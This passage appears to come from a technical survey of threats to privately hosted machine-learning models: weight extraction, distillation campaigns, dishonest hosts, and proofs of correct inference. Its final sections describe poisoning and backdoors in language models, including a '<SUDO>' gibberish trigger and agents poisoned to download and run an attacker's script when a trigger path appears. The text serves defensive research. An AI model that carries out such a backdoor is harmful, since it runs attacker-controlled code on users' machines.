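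The attack recovers only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past the nonlinear steps before that layer. Earlier researchers had recovered complete networks, but only small ones built with ReLU. The stolen layer is a small part of a language model and has no immediate practical use, although it reveals the model's width, which providers keep secret.

Systems that compute on encrypted data can expose more than the commercial services did in 2024. In the digit network with separate keys, for example, the user decrypts all ten scores, which are almost exact. Counting singular values would fail there, because ten scores are too few to reveal 64 hidden numbers, but the method should work on a language model that returned its whole score list this way. An owner who decrypts the results can pass on only the chosen token. If the user decrypts them, the host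 must remove the other scores while they are still encrypted, which adds computation to every prediction.

### Users who break the protocol

A user who takes part in the computation can copy a model much more effectively than one who only queries it. Many systems are hybrids, in which the host multiplies by the weights using homomorphic encryption, and the host and user compute ReLU together using multi-party computation. Between these steps, each holds a share of every intermediate value. The two shares add up to the value, but neither party can learn anything about it from their own share alone. If the value is 6, for example, the user might hold 50 and the host −44.

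Most of these protocols assume that the user is honest but curious and therefore passes on each share unchanged. *MUSE* (Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) showed that a user who alters the shares can work out the model's weights. Suppose the user passes on 51 instead of 50. This raises the value by 1, to 7, and if the next step multiplies it by a weight of 3, the score rises by 3. The user can find the weight by comparing this score with the one from an honest run. The user can also add a large negative number to a neuron's value, so that ReLU turns it into zero and the neuron no longer affects the computation. By turning off some neurons and slightly changing the values of others, the user can examine weights deep inside the network separately. This attack needs far fewer queries than ordinary extraction, because ordinary inputs reach those weights only through all the layers before them.

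*SEEK* (2022) extended the attack to services that return only a class label. It extracts each layer independently, so each weight is no harder to extract in a deeper network. On ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, it needed fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a complete copy could still take around 550 million queries, or about 17 years at one query per second. Copying only one layer, such as the one an owner has adapted to private data, would take fewer queries.

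The remedy is to make altered shares detectable. In a simple version, the host picks two secret numbers, say 7 and 12, and the user receives the share 50 together with a check value, 7 × 50 + 12 = 362. A user who passes on 51 would have to supply 369, but can't calculate this without knowing the 7. The two parties have to create and verify such values under encryption for every intermediate number, which adds work. MUSE included a protocol of this kind, and *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presented one that takes less work. A variant of the SIMC protocol takes as much work as MUSE once the user's input arrives, but less in the preparation beforehand.

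These checks force the user to follow the protocol, but the user still receives the prediction. In the genomic system described earlier, even a user who follows the protocol sees the intermediate values, so checking shares would not help.

The arithmetic of private computation can also leak information. Many attacks that recover whole networks look for the corner in ReLU. A neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 6) outputs zero up to x = 3 and rises after that. A user who finds where the output starts to change knows that the neuron's sum is zero there, which fixes the ratio of its weights. Smooth activation functions have no corner, so they seemed harder to attack.

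Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, found that private systems create a substitute for ReLU's corner. These systems work with whole numbers modulo a fixed number, so a value that grows too large wraps around without warning. In the lending example, the modulus is 1009 and the scale is 50. The application (8, 1) correctly scores 19 because 50 × 19 = 950 is below the modulus. The application (9, 1) should score 21, but 50 × 21 = 1050 wraps around to 41, which decrypts to 1. This jump shows where the value passed the limit, just as ReLU's corner shows where its input passed zero.

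Zhang and colleagues used such jumps to recover all the weights of networks with smooth, unbounded activation functions, and needed less precise outputs than earlier methods did. Their preprint tests the attack on image classifiers and other small-scale benchmarks, not language models. A larger modulus makes wraparound rarer, but a host cannot easily reject extremely large inputs when they are encrypted.

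### Training on the answers

A competitor can build a model of similar ability without the weights by sending the original millions of prompts, saving the answers and training its own model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It works equally well whether the original's weights are readable, encrypted or held in protected hardware.

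Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests.

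The prompts focused on what was most useful for training, such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to grade answers against set criteria so that another model could learn from the grades. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a letter to a US House committee. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter describes methods that combine generating training data, cleaning data on a large scale and training on preferences, which goes beyond collecting answers.

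Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check its logs, and Anthropic uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI have since accused the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

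Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they give is wrong. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. The claim that distillation is the core of the strategy depends on how much the exchanges improved the resulting models, which counting them doesn't show.

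### What the defences cost honest users

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries from one account. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, and many honest programmers use more than that. A limit low enough to stop the copying would also block those programmers. Limits that apply across accounts require the provider to keep and compare records of everyone's queries, which Carlini and colleagues consider a significant privacy risk.

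Coarser outputs give honest users less information. A doctor who sees only "benign" can't tell whether the model was 99% or 51% confident. Removing the bias feature would hurt developers who use it to keep answers in a required format. Carlini and colleagues propose letting users ban tokens instead of adjusting their scores, which would preserve some of these uses and still block their attack. Adding noise to the scores also hinders extraction, but can make the answers worse for everyone. None of these defenses does much to prevent distillation, which trains on the text of the answers.

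A provider can, however, withhold the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that this reasoning is the most valuable material for distillation. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* described new methods that, on early evidence, had cut the amount of data reaching distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier to detect extraction attempts, and bans or limits persistent offenders. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

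Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, so up to 1,000 of every million honest requests would fail. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, which can affect honest customers too. Several developers had to rewrite software that relied on the reasoning, and Anthropic gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

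The reported reduction is based on Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long it will last. The reduction also cannot include copying that Anthropic fails to recognise. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers buy records of other people's conversations with the models. The accounts that produced these records are legitimate, so a detector would find nothing unusual in their traffic.

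The American agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. This could harm an honest user mistaken for a distiller more than a refusal would, because the user may rely on a slightly worse program or medical summary instead of looking elsewhere.

To watermark a model, its owner trains it to give an unexpected answer to a few secret inputs, which has very little effect on honest users. A lender might train its model to approve one absurd application that no real customer would make. If a competitor's model approves it too, the competitor probably copied the lender's. But a competitor that extracts the model by training a copy on its answers to ordinary questions may never come across that application, so the owner needs a watermark that survives extraction.

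*Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) calls proof of ownership a weak form of protection. The owner must already suspect that a model is a copy and be able to query it, and by then the theft has happened. A thief can also try to remove, overwrite or disable the watermark.

Encrypting users' inputs makes some of these defences harder to use. Anthropic's classifier flags suspicious requests, but a host that receives only ciphertexts can't read the requests. The host can still notice thousands of accounts with the same payment method, or accounts that reach their limits on the first day. It could also run the classifier under encryption, but if only the user has the key, only the user can read the result. In a trusted execution environment, the detector can run inside the protected program next to the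 model. Watermarks avoid the problem because the owner adds them before encrypting the weights, and nobody has to read the users' inputs.

### A host with a user account

An honest-but-curious host that sees only encrypted predictions cannot copy the model by any of these methods. Even if it knows every input, it lacks the decrypted predictions it would need to fit weights or train a copy. This holds as long as nobody decrypts ciphertexts for the host, since the responses can reveal the secret key.

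This changes if the host opens an ordinary user account. It can then submit (1, 0) and (0, 1) and read the weights from the answers, without tampering with the computation. If users send their inputs unencrypted, the host also has a large collection of realistic inputs to resubmit from its own account. These are probably better for distillation than invented ones.

The number of predictions a host can collect depends on who decrypts them. If the model owner does, it can count the predictions and refuse to continue. If the owner and the user decrypt together, the owner can still count the predictions but doesn't see them. If the user alone has the key, a host with an account can run as many predictions as its computers allow without the owner finding out.

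With a trusted execution environment, the protected program can count the queries. It must keep the count across restarts, or the host can reset it to zero by restarting the program. Without trusted permanent storage, the owner has to keep the count on its own server.

A bank that runs a vendor's model in its own building can query it day and night without fraudulent accounts. If the server has no outside connection, the vendor can't compare the bank's queries with those of other customers. The vendor then has to rely on the contract, a watermark and limits built into the protected program.

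Homomorphic encryption slows this kind of copying considerably. The fastest encrypted Llama-3-8B system takes 21.6 seconds per prompt to produce the first token of an answer. At that rate, getting only the first token of each answer to sixteen million prompts, about the number of exchanges Anthropic counted, would take eleven years. Protected hardware runs the model at nearly normal speed, so it does not slow copying in this way.

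## A host that alters the prediction, and proofs of correct inference

A malicious host can change a prediction without being able to read it. In the two-weight lending model, the host can return (39, 258) instead of the encrypted score (39, 358). This lowers the decrypted score from 11 to 9, so the lender refuses the application. The host only needs to know that the scheme multiplies messages by 50, which is public.

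A better homomorphic scheme would not prevent this. The pair (0, 100) decrypts to 2, so the host subtracted an encryption of 2 from an encryption of 11, and homomorphic schemes are designed to allow such operations. An owner can protect a stored file with a tag that reveals any change to the ciphertext, but the tag would fail after the first addition because honest computation also changes ciphertexts.

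The host can also alter the stored weights. If it replaces (7, 66) with (7, 16), the first weight falls from 2 to 1 for every later applicant, and the application (4, 1) scores 7.

### Cheaper models, old answers and silence

A host may also cheat to save money. *NanoZK* (2026) calls it model substitution when a provider silently swaps in a cheaper model, stores the weights at too low a precision or returns saved answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, also lists skipping layers, shortening prompts and reducing reasoning effort. A user who sees only the output text can't detect these changes if the host makes them rarely.

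All of this works on encrypted models too. A host that skips the second weight in the lending example halves its work and returns 4 × (7, 66) = (28, 264), which decrypts to 8. It can also save the pair (39, 358) and return it for somebody else's application, adding an encryption of zero to disguise the reuse. No check can stop the host from returning nothing, but the user will notice.

If the host signs the result, the signature proves that the result came from the host and has not changed since, but not that it is correct. The host can sign (39, 258) as easily as (39, 358). A signed false answer is useful only as evidence, once somebody has shown by other means that it is false. With attestation, the hardware signs instead, so the user has to trust the manufacturer.

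Running the model again elsewhere would reveal many alterations, but somebody other than the host would need the weights and enough computers to run it. Two unaltered runs can also give different outputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and that order depends on the software and on how many requests the machine processes together. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one token and therefore every token after it.

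### Freivalds' test

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than calculating it. In 1977 Freivalds published a test that checks a claimed product AB = C by multiplying both sides by a random list of numbers. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the host claims that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

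The checker picks r = (1, 2) and computes Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), then A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). The claimed product C gives Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143), so it passes. If the host had changed the 22 to 23, the first number of Cr would be 19 + 46 = 65 instead of 63, and the checker would reject the product.

The host must not know r in advance. If it knew that r was (1, 2), it could change the first row of C to (21, 21), which also gives 21 + 42 = 63. If the checker chooses each number in r at random from a million values, a wrong product has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A second, independent test reduces this to one in a trillion. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, while calculating the product the usual way takes 69 billion.

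*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used this test to combine a slow, trusted processor with a fast, untrusted one. A trusted execution environment sends the matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor on the same machine and checks the results. It computes the nonlinear steps itself, which are only about 1.5% of the work in VGG16, an image classifier.

For a single input, the environment does part of the test in advance. Suppose a layer's weights are the matrix B and the environment's secret list is again (1, 2). The environment multiplies B by the list once and keeps the result, (17, 23). When the input (1, 2) arrives, the graphics processor returns (19, 22), and the environment checks that 19 × 1 + 22 × 2 and 1 × 17 + 2 × 23 are equal, which they are, at 63. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The environment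 can reuse the secret list because the host never sees it. The environment also no longer needs the weights in its protected memory, which reduces the space VGG16 needs there from 550 MB to 36 MB.

The environment can also hide the user's input. It adds random numbers, say (10, 20), to the input (1, 2) and sends the sum, (11, 22), to the graphics processor, which returns (209, 242). The environment has already computed the result for (10, 20), which is (190, 220), and subtracts it to get (19, 22), the result for the original input.

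Tramèr and Boneh processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs in the same time as when they ran everything inside the protected area, or 4 to 11 times as many when they also hid the inputs. To allow exact comparison, they converted all values to whole numbers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

The graphics processor receives the weights in readable form, so the host can copy them. Adding random numbers to the weights would not save any work, because the environment would have to multiply every new input by those numbers, which is as much work as the original product. *SecureNets* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2018) transforms the matrices to hide both the data and the model and also checks the results, but it was tested only in simulations of four- and five-layer networks. *Maverick* (2026) applies the delegation of matrix-vector products to language models.

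### Committing to the weights

The verifier in Freivalds' test needs the weights or numbers computed from them, and the user of a commercial model has neither. A zero-knowledge proof lets the host convince the user that a particular hidden model produced the answer, without revealing anything else about the weights. In most of these systems, the host also owns the model.

The host first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. In the lending model, with all arithmetic modulo 47, the host commits to the weight 2 by picking the random number 4 and publishing 2² × 3⁴ = 324, which reduces to 42. For the weight 3, it picks 1 and publishes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Any other weight could also produce 42 with a suitable random number, so the published value doesn't reveal the weight.

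For the application (4, 1), the host announces the score, 11, and a proof. The proof here is the same combination of the host's random numbers, 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17. To check the score, the user computes 42⁴ × 24 from the commitments and 2¹¹ × 3¹⁷ from the announcement. Both leave a remainder of 7, so the user accepts.

A host that used the weight 1 instead of 2 would get a score of 7 and need a different number to go with it. To find that number, the host would have to know which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 47. Anyone can find that power by trial with numbers this small, but nobody knows an efficient method on ordinary computers when the numbers are large enough. Finding the power is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the commitments in *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) also depend on its difficulty.

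### Checking a whole network

A network also multiplies hidden numbers together, which this small scheme cannot handle. Most recent systems use the sumcheck protocol for that. Take the top left entry of the product above, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The numbers 1 and 2 are the values of 1 + k at k = 0 and k = 1, and 5 and 7 are the values of 5 + 2k. The two terms of the sum are therefore the values of

(1 + k)(5 + 2k) = 5 + 7k + 2k².

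The host sends this polynomial. The user checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 14, add up to 19, and then picks a random k, say 3, where the polynomial gives 44. The host then proves from its commitments that 1 + k is 4 and 5 + 2k is 11 when k is 3, and the user checks that 4 × 11 is 44. A host that claimed a sum of 20 would have to send a different polynomial of degree two, which could match the correct one at no more than two values of k. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The user doesn't have to be online, because the host can derive each random k from a hash of everything it has sent so far.

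Nonlinear steps use tables instead of polynomials. For ReLU, a public table contains rows such as (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and the host proves that every input-output pair in its computation is a row of that table. Suppose a simpler table has entries 0, 1 and 2, and the host used 1, 1 and 2. For a random number β, the sum 1/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 2) equals 2/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 2), where the numerator 2 counts how often the host used the entry 1. If the host also used 7, which is not in the table, the first sum would include 1/(β + 7), and the table's entries could match it only by a very unlikely coincidence.

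### Proofs for language models, 2024 to 2026

Sun and colleagues described their system, zkLLM, as the first designed specifically for language models. It proved the output of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, works on GPT-2-sized models and takes about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Sable*, by Solberg (2026) of the company MoonMath.ai, handles a model with 32 billion weights and much longer texts. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic, and the table uses his figures for it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reran zkLLM on a smaller model.

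| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes | Under 200 kB | 1–3 s | Yes |
| zkLLM, run again in 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one graphics processor | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 220 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, on one H100 | About 18.8 MB per request | Solberg gives no figure | Yes |

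Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights to process each token, so FlashProve does less work than the model's size suggests. By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token, the most likely next one. According to Solberg, a FlashProve user cannot detect that the host cut a reply short. *Sable* proves every token of a reply, including any random choices and the decision to stop.

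Sable's proofs expose some values from inside the computation, and Solberg calculates that around 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. He therefore recommends Sable for open models and for auditors. But a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A host could do less work by proving only the answers that an auditor later picks at random. If the auditor picked one in a hundred, the proofs would increase the total computation by about half.

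Because ordinary rounding is unpredictable, the host has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. Compared with the original Qwen2.5-32B, this version has 8.3% higher perplexity and picks the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. The loss was smaller for two newer models, whose scores on standard tests fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. The host must serve this slightly worse version to users, since a proof about it would not cover answers from the original.

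Song avoids the whole-number version by checking randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation, each within a tolerance for rounding. The default settings can detect cheating only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. That catches a host that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but a host that replaces 49% of the tokens stays below that threshold. A host with half of its computation wrong would escape 105 random checks with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The proof needs that many checks because the host can privately prepare a huge number of versions and submit only one that passes. Detecting smaller deviations takes more checks, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion. In a test with a model of only 0.6 billion weights, a proof with fewer checks took 450 seconds.

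Verifying a proof can take longer than repeating the computation. For one transformer block, *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports that creating an 18,780-byte proof took 41 seconds and verifying it took 0.18 seconds. Someone with the weights could recompute the block in 0.09 seconds, so the proof is useful mainly to people who don't have the weights.

Protocols with weaker guarantees can be much faster. The one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation and 12 milliseconds to verify it. It relies on an assumption about neural networks instead of a cryptographic one. Its proofs are about 3.4 MB and include some of the model's weights.

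### Proofs about ciphertexts

A host that stores only encrypted weights cannot use any of these systems as they stand, because they require the readable weights to create the proof. It can, however, prove that it performed the agreed operations on the ciphertexts. In the lending example, the statement to prove is

(39, 358) = 4 × (7, 66) + 1 × (11, 94).

The host can see everything in this statement, so it needs no secret to produce the proof. The altered pair (39, 258) fails, and so does a saved answer to a different application. The key holder can require a valid proof before decrypting, which also blocks the invented ciphertexts that reveal the secret key. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) requires that the key holder always accept an honest result and that no efficient host have more than a negligible chance of getting a wrong one accepted.

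These proofs require a lot of computation. Cascudo, Costache and colleagues explain in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) that proof systems usually work with single numbers modulo a prime, while a homomorphic ciphertext consists of long polynomials, each of which can take up 100 to 600 KB. The host also has to prove every step that keeps the noise under control, and these steps involve rounding.

Cascudo and colleagues tested their method on three small networks with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, each classifying 4,096 examples at once. For the largest network, proving the rounding steps took just under six minutes on one processor core. They estimate that their previous method would have taken at least an hour and 20 minutes on up to 48 cores. They calculated the time for the other parts of the proof from separate measurements instead of running a complete proof. Verifying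 each part takes between a fraction of a second and about two seconds, but nobody has timed the whole verification.

Encrypting the weights would make these proofs longer. The smallest network has hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and uses 48 ciphertext multiplications, one to square each neuron's output. That count implies that its weights are unencrypted, because encrypted weights would require another ciphertext multiplication for every connection, adding 30 × 32 + 32 × 16 + 16 × 2 = 1,504. No comparable proof exists for a language model.

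Alternatively, the host can compute the proof under encryption, treating the hidden messages as ordinary numbers. This can be faster, but only someone with the secret key can verify the proof, and the method does not work with CKKS, the scheme the encrypted language models use. A malicious host can also learn from whether the key holder accepts or rejects its proofs.

Some checks do not use proofs. Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics*, encode the data before encryption so that the user can recognise a wrong result after decrypting it. This less than tripled the computation in one of their applications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds low-overhead checks for language models on top of methods that hide the user's input, and warns that each method allows different attacks.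 *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) studies attacks on lightweight schemes by a host that has only the public evaluation keys. An owner who chooses such a check for its speed should find out whether anyone has broken it.

### Whether the committed model is any good

A lender could commit to the weights 2 and 0 instead of 2 and 3. Every proof would still be valid, but every score would ignore the applicant's second number. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a proof connects the answer to the committed weights, but not to any reference model or to a particular amount of computation.

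A model owner who uses someone else's host can avoid this problem by making the commitment itself. So can users of an open model, if they can recompute the commitment from the published weights, as Sable allows. Users of a secret model need another way to learn about its quality. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how the owner can prove a hidden model's performance on a set of test questions. If that proof and the proof of an answer contain the same commitment, the user knows that the tested model produced the answer.

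A model that passes its tests can still answer other questions badly, and someone who poisoned it could have made sure that it passed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes proofs of how an owner trained a language model. These proofs could show that the owner followed the stated procedure, but not that the training examples were true.

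## Manipulated inputs and poisoned training data

A host that follows the protocol perfectly can still produce a wrong decision if the input or the weights were already wrong before encryption. Suppose an applicant to the two-weight lender has the numbers (4, 1), which score 11, and somebody changes them to (3, 1) on the way to the host. The host computes

3 × (7, 66) + 1 × (11, 94) = (32, 292).

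The key holder computes 292 + 5 × 32 = 452, divides by 50 and rounds to 9, and the lender refuses the application. A proof of correct inference would not help, because 9 is the correct score for (3, 1). An applicant can also exaggerate to get approved.

Homomorphic encryption guarantees that the decrypted result is f(x), where f is the model the owner encrypted and x is the input the host received. It does not guarantee that x describes the applicant or that f learned from honest examples. The same is true of a trusted execution environment.

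### Small changes that flip the answer

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly. If a model scores applicants on only two values, an applicant has to tell a noticeable lie to change the answer, but if it uses thousands of values, many tiny changes can add up.

Suppose a classifier takes a picture's 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of 1 or −1, adds the results, and reports a tumour if the total is above zero. A healthy scan scores −60. An attacker raises every pixel with weight 1 by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01. This adds 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 to the score, so the scan scores 40 and the classifier reports a tumour, although the picture looks the same. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 1.

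The attacker therefore needs to know which way to change each pixel. In this classifier, the weights give the directions. In a deeper network, the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each input number changes slightly. Anyone who can read the weights can compute the whole gradient in about the time of a few predictions, but encrypting the weights prevents this.

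An attacker who can query the model can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and comparing the scores. An image of 10,000 pixels requires 10,001 queries. The encrypted image classifier described earlier takes 403 seconds per prediction, so these queries would take about 47 days. Trusted hardware causes no such delay. Returning only a label makes the gradient harder to estimate, but an attacker who has already extracted a copy of the model can compute gradients on the copy.

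The attacker can also prepare the picture on a different model trained for the same task, without querying the secret model. Suppose 8,500 of this substitute's 10,000 weights have the same sign as the secret model's. Changes based on the substitute's weights then add (8,500 − 1,500) × 0.01 = 70 to the secret model's score, raising it from −60 to 10. Such transferred attacks should work especially well if the owner has adapted a public model and encrypted only the adaptation, because the attacker can then compute gradients on the public original.

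Randomised smoothing, a defence analysed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), works without readable weights. It adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers, so a small change to the input changes the average only slightly. A host can add noise to an encrypted input and average encrypted scores without reading either, but it has to run the model several times. The method protects only against changes much smaller than the noise, and more noise makes the answers less accurate.

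### Poisoning with 250 documents

Poisoning means putting harmful examples into a model's training data. If false examples push the lender's second weight from 3 to 5, the owner encrypts it as (11, 194) instead of (11, 94), and the application (1, 2) scores 12 instead of 8. The lender might notice this, because the wrong weight affects nearly every application. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the answers only for inputs that contain a trigger.

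Language models learn from web text that anyone can write, and image models often learn from pictures downloaded from a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired addresses on such a list and put new pictures there. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, this way for about $60.

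Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean a huge amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

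Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were supposed to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers had the models continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity increase of 50 already means noticeably worse text.

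A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents affected the smallest model later and about half as strongly as the others. With 500 documents, the curves for all four models nearly coincide.

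Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An owner who fine-tunes an open model on examples from contractors therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a few poisoned examples.

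The backdoor in the pretraining experiments made the model write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the full training of a commercial assistant. A similar backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training a model on clean text. Anthropic points out that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer to add more poisoned text.

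### Backdoors that run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included fine-tuning. They trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

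The more effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which someone at the targeted company might type in an ordinary request. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in plain prose, for example in a note about a software fix. After all the clean training, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller agents. When the poisoned documents imitated conversations instead, the largest agent's rate was 3.2%.

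The attack needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor. In the prose version, 0.1% of the training data was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. The largest agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% at the full amount. Both figures allow 32 attempts per request, and the 1.4% comes from a single run. The 250-document result therefore doesn't carry over to this behaviour, though a low success rate may be enough for an attacker with thousands of potential victims.

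It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor became stronger with size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models favour one of two names. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The results may differ because a preference shows up in ordinary answers, where clean training can correct it, while clean training data never contains a backdoor's secret trigger.

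Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning to the owner. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. If the owner then encrypts the weights, the decrypted answers match those of the unencrypted model, including its answers to the trigger.

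### A signature as the trigger

Anyone who learns a backdoor's fixed trigger can use it. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues used public-key cryptography to make a backdoor that only the attacker can use. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company hides a backdoor in the model and then sells applicants advice on which digits to change to get approved.

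The backdoor checks a digital signature. The RSA keys from the key-release example work here too, with 33 and 3 as the public key and 7 as the secret key. Suppose the lender's form also asks for the size of the loan, and the model without the backdoor ignores the cents. The attacker writes the application (3, 1) as 31, raises 31 to the power of 7, and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, is the signature. The applicant puts it in the cents by asking for $5,000.04.

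The backdoored model raises 4 to the power of 3 and gets 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. This matches the application, so the model approves it despite the score of 9. If an applicant with (2, 0) copies the four cents, the check fails because the remainder is still 31 and this application requires 20. That applicant needs 26 cents and has to buy that number from the attacker. With keys of realistic length, nobody else knows an efficient way to find the number.

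In the full construction, the input has three parts: the ordinary data w, the answer y that the attacker wants, and a signature σ. If h is the honest model, the backdoored model returns

- y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
- h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

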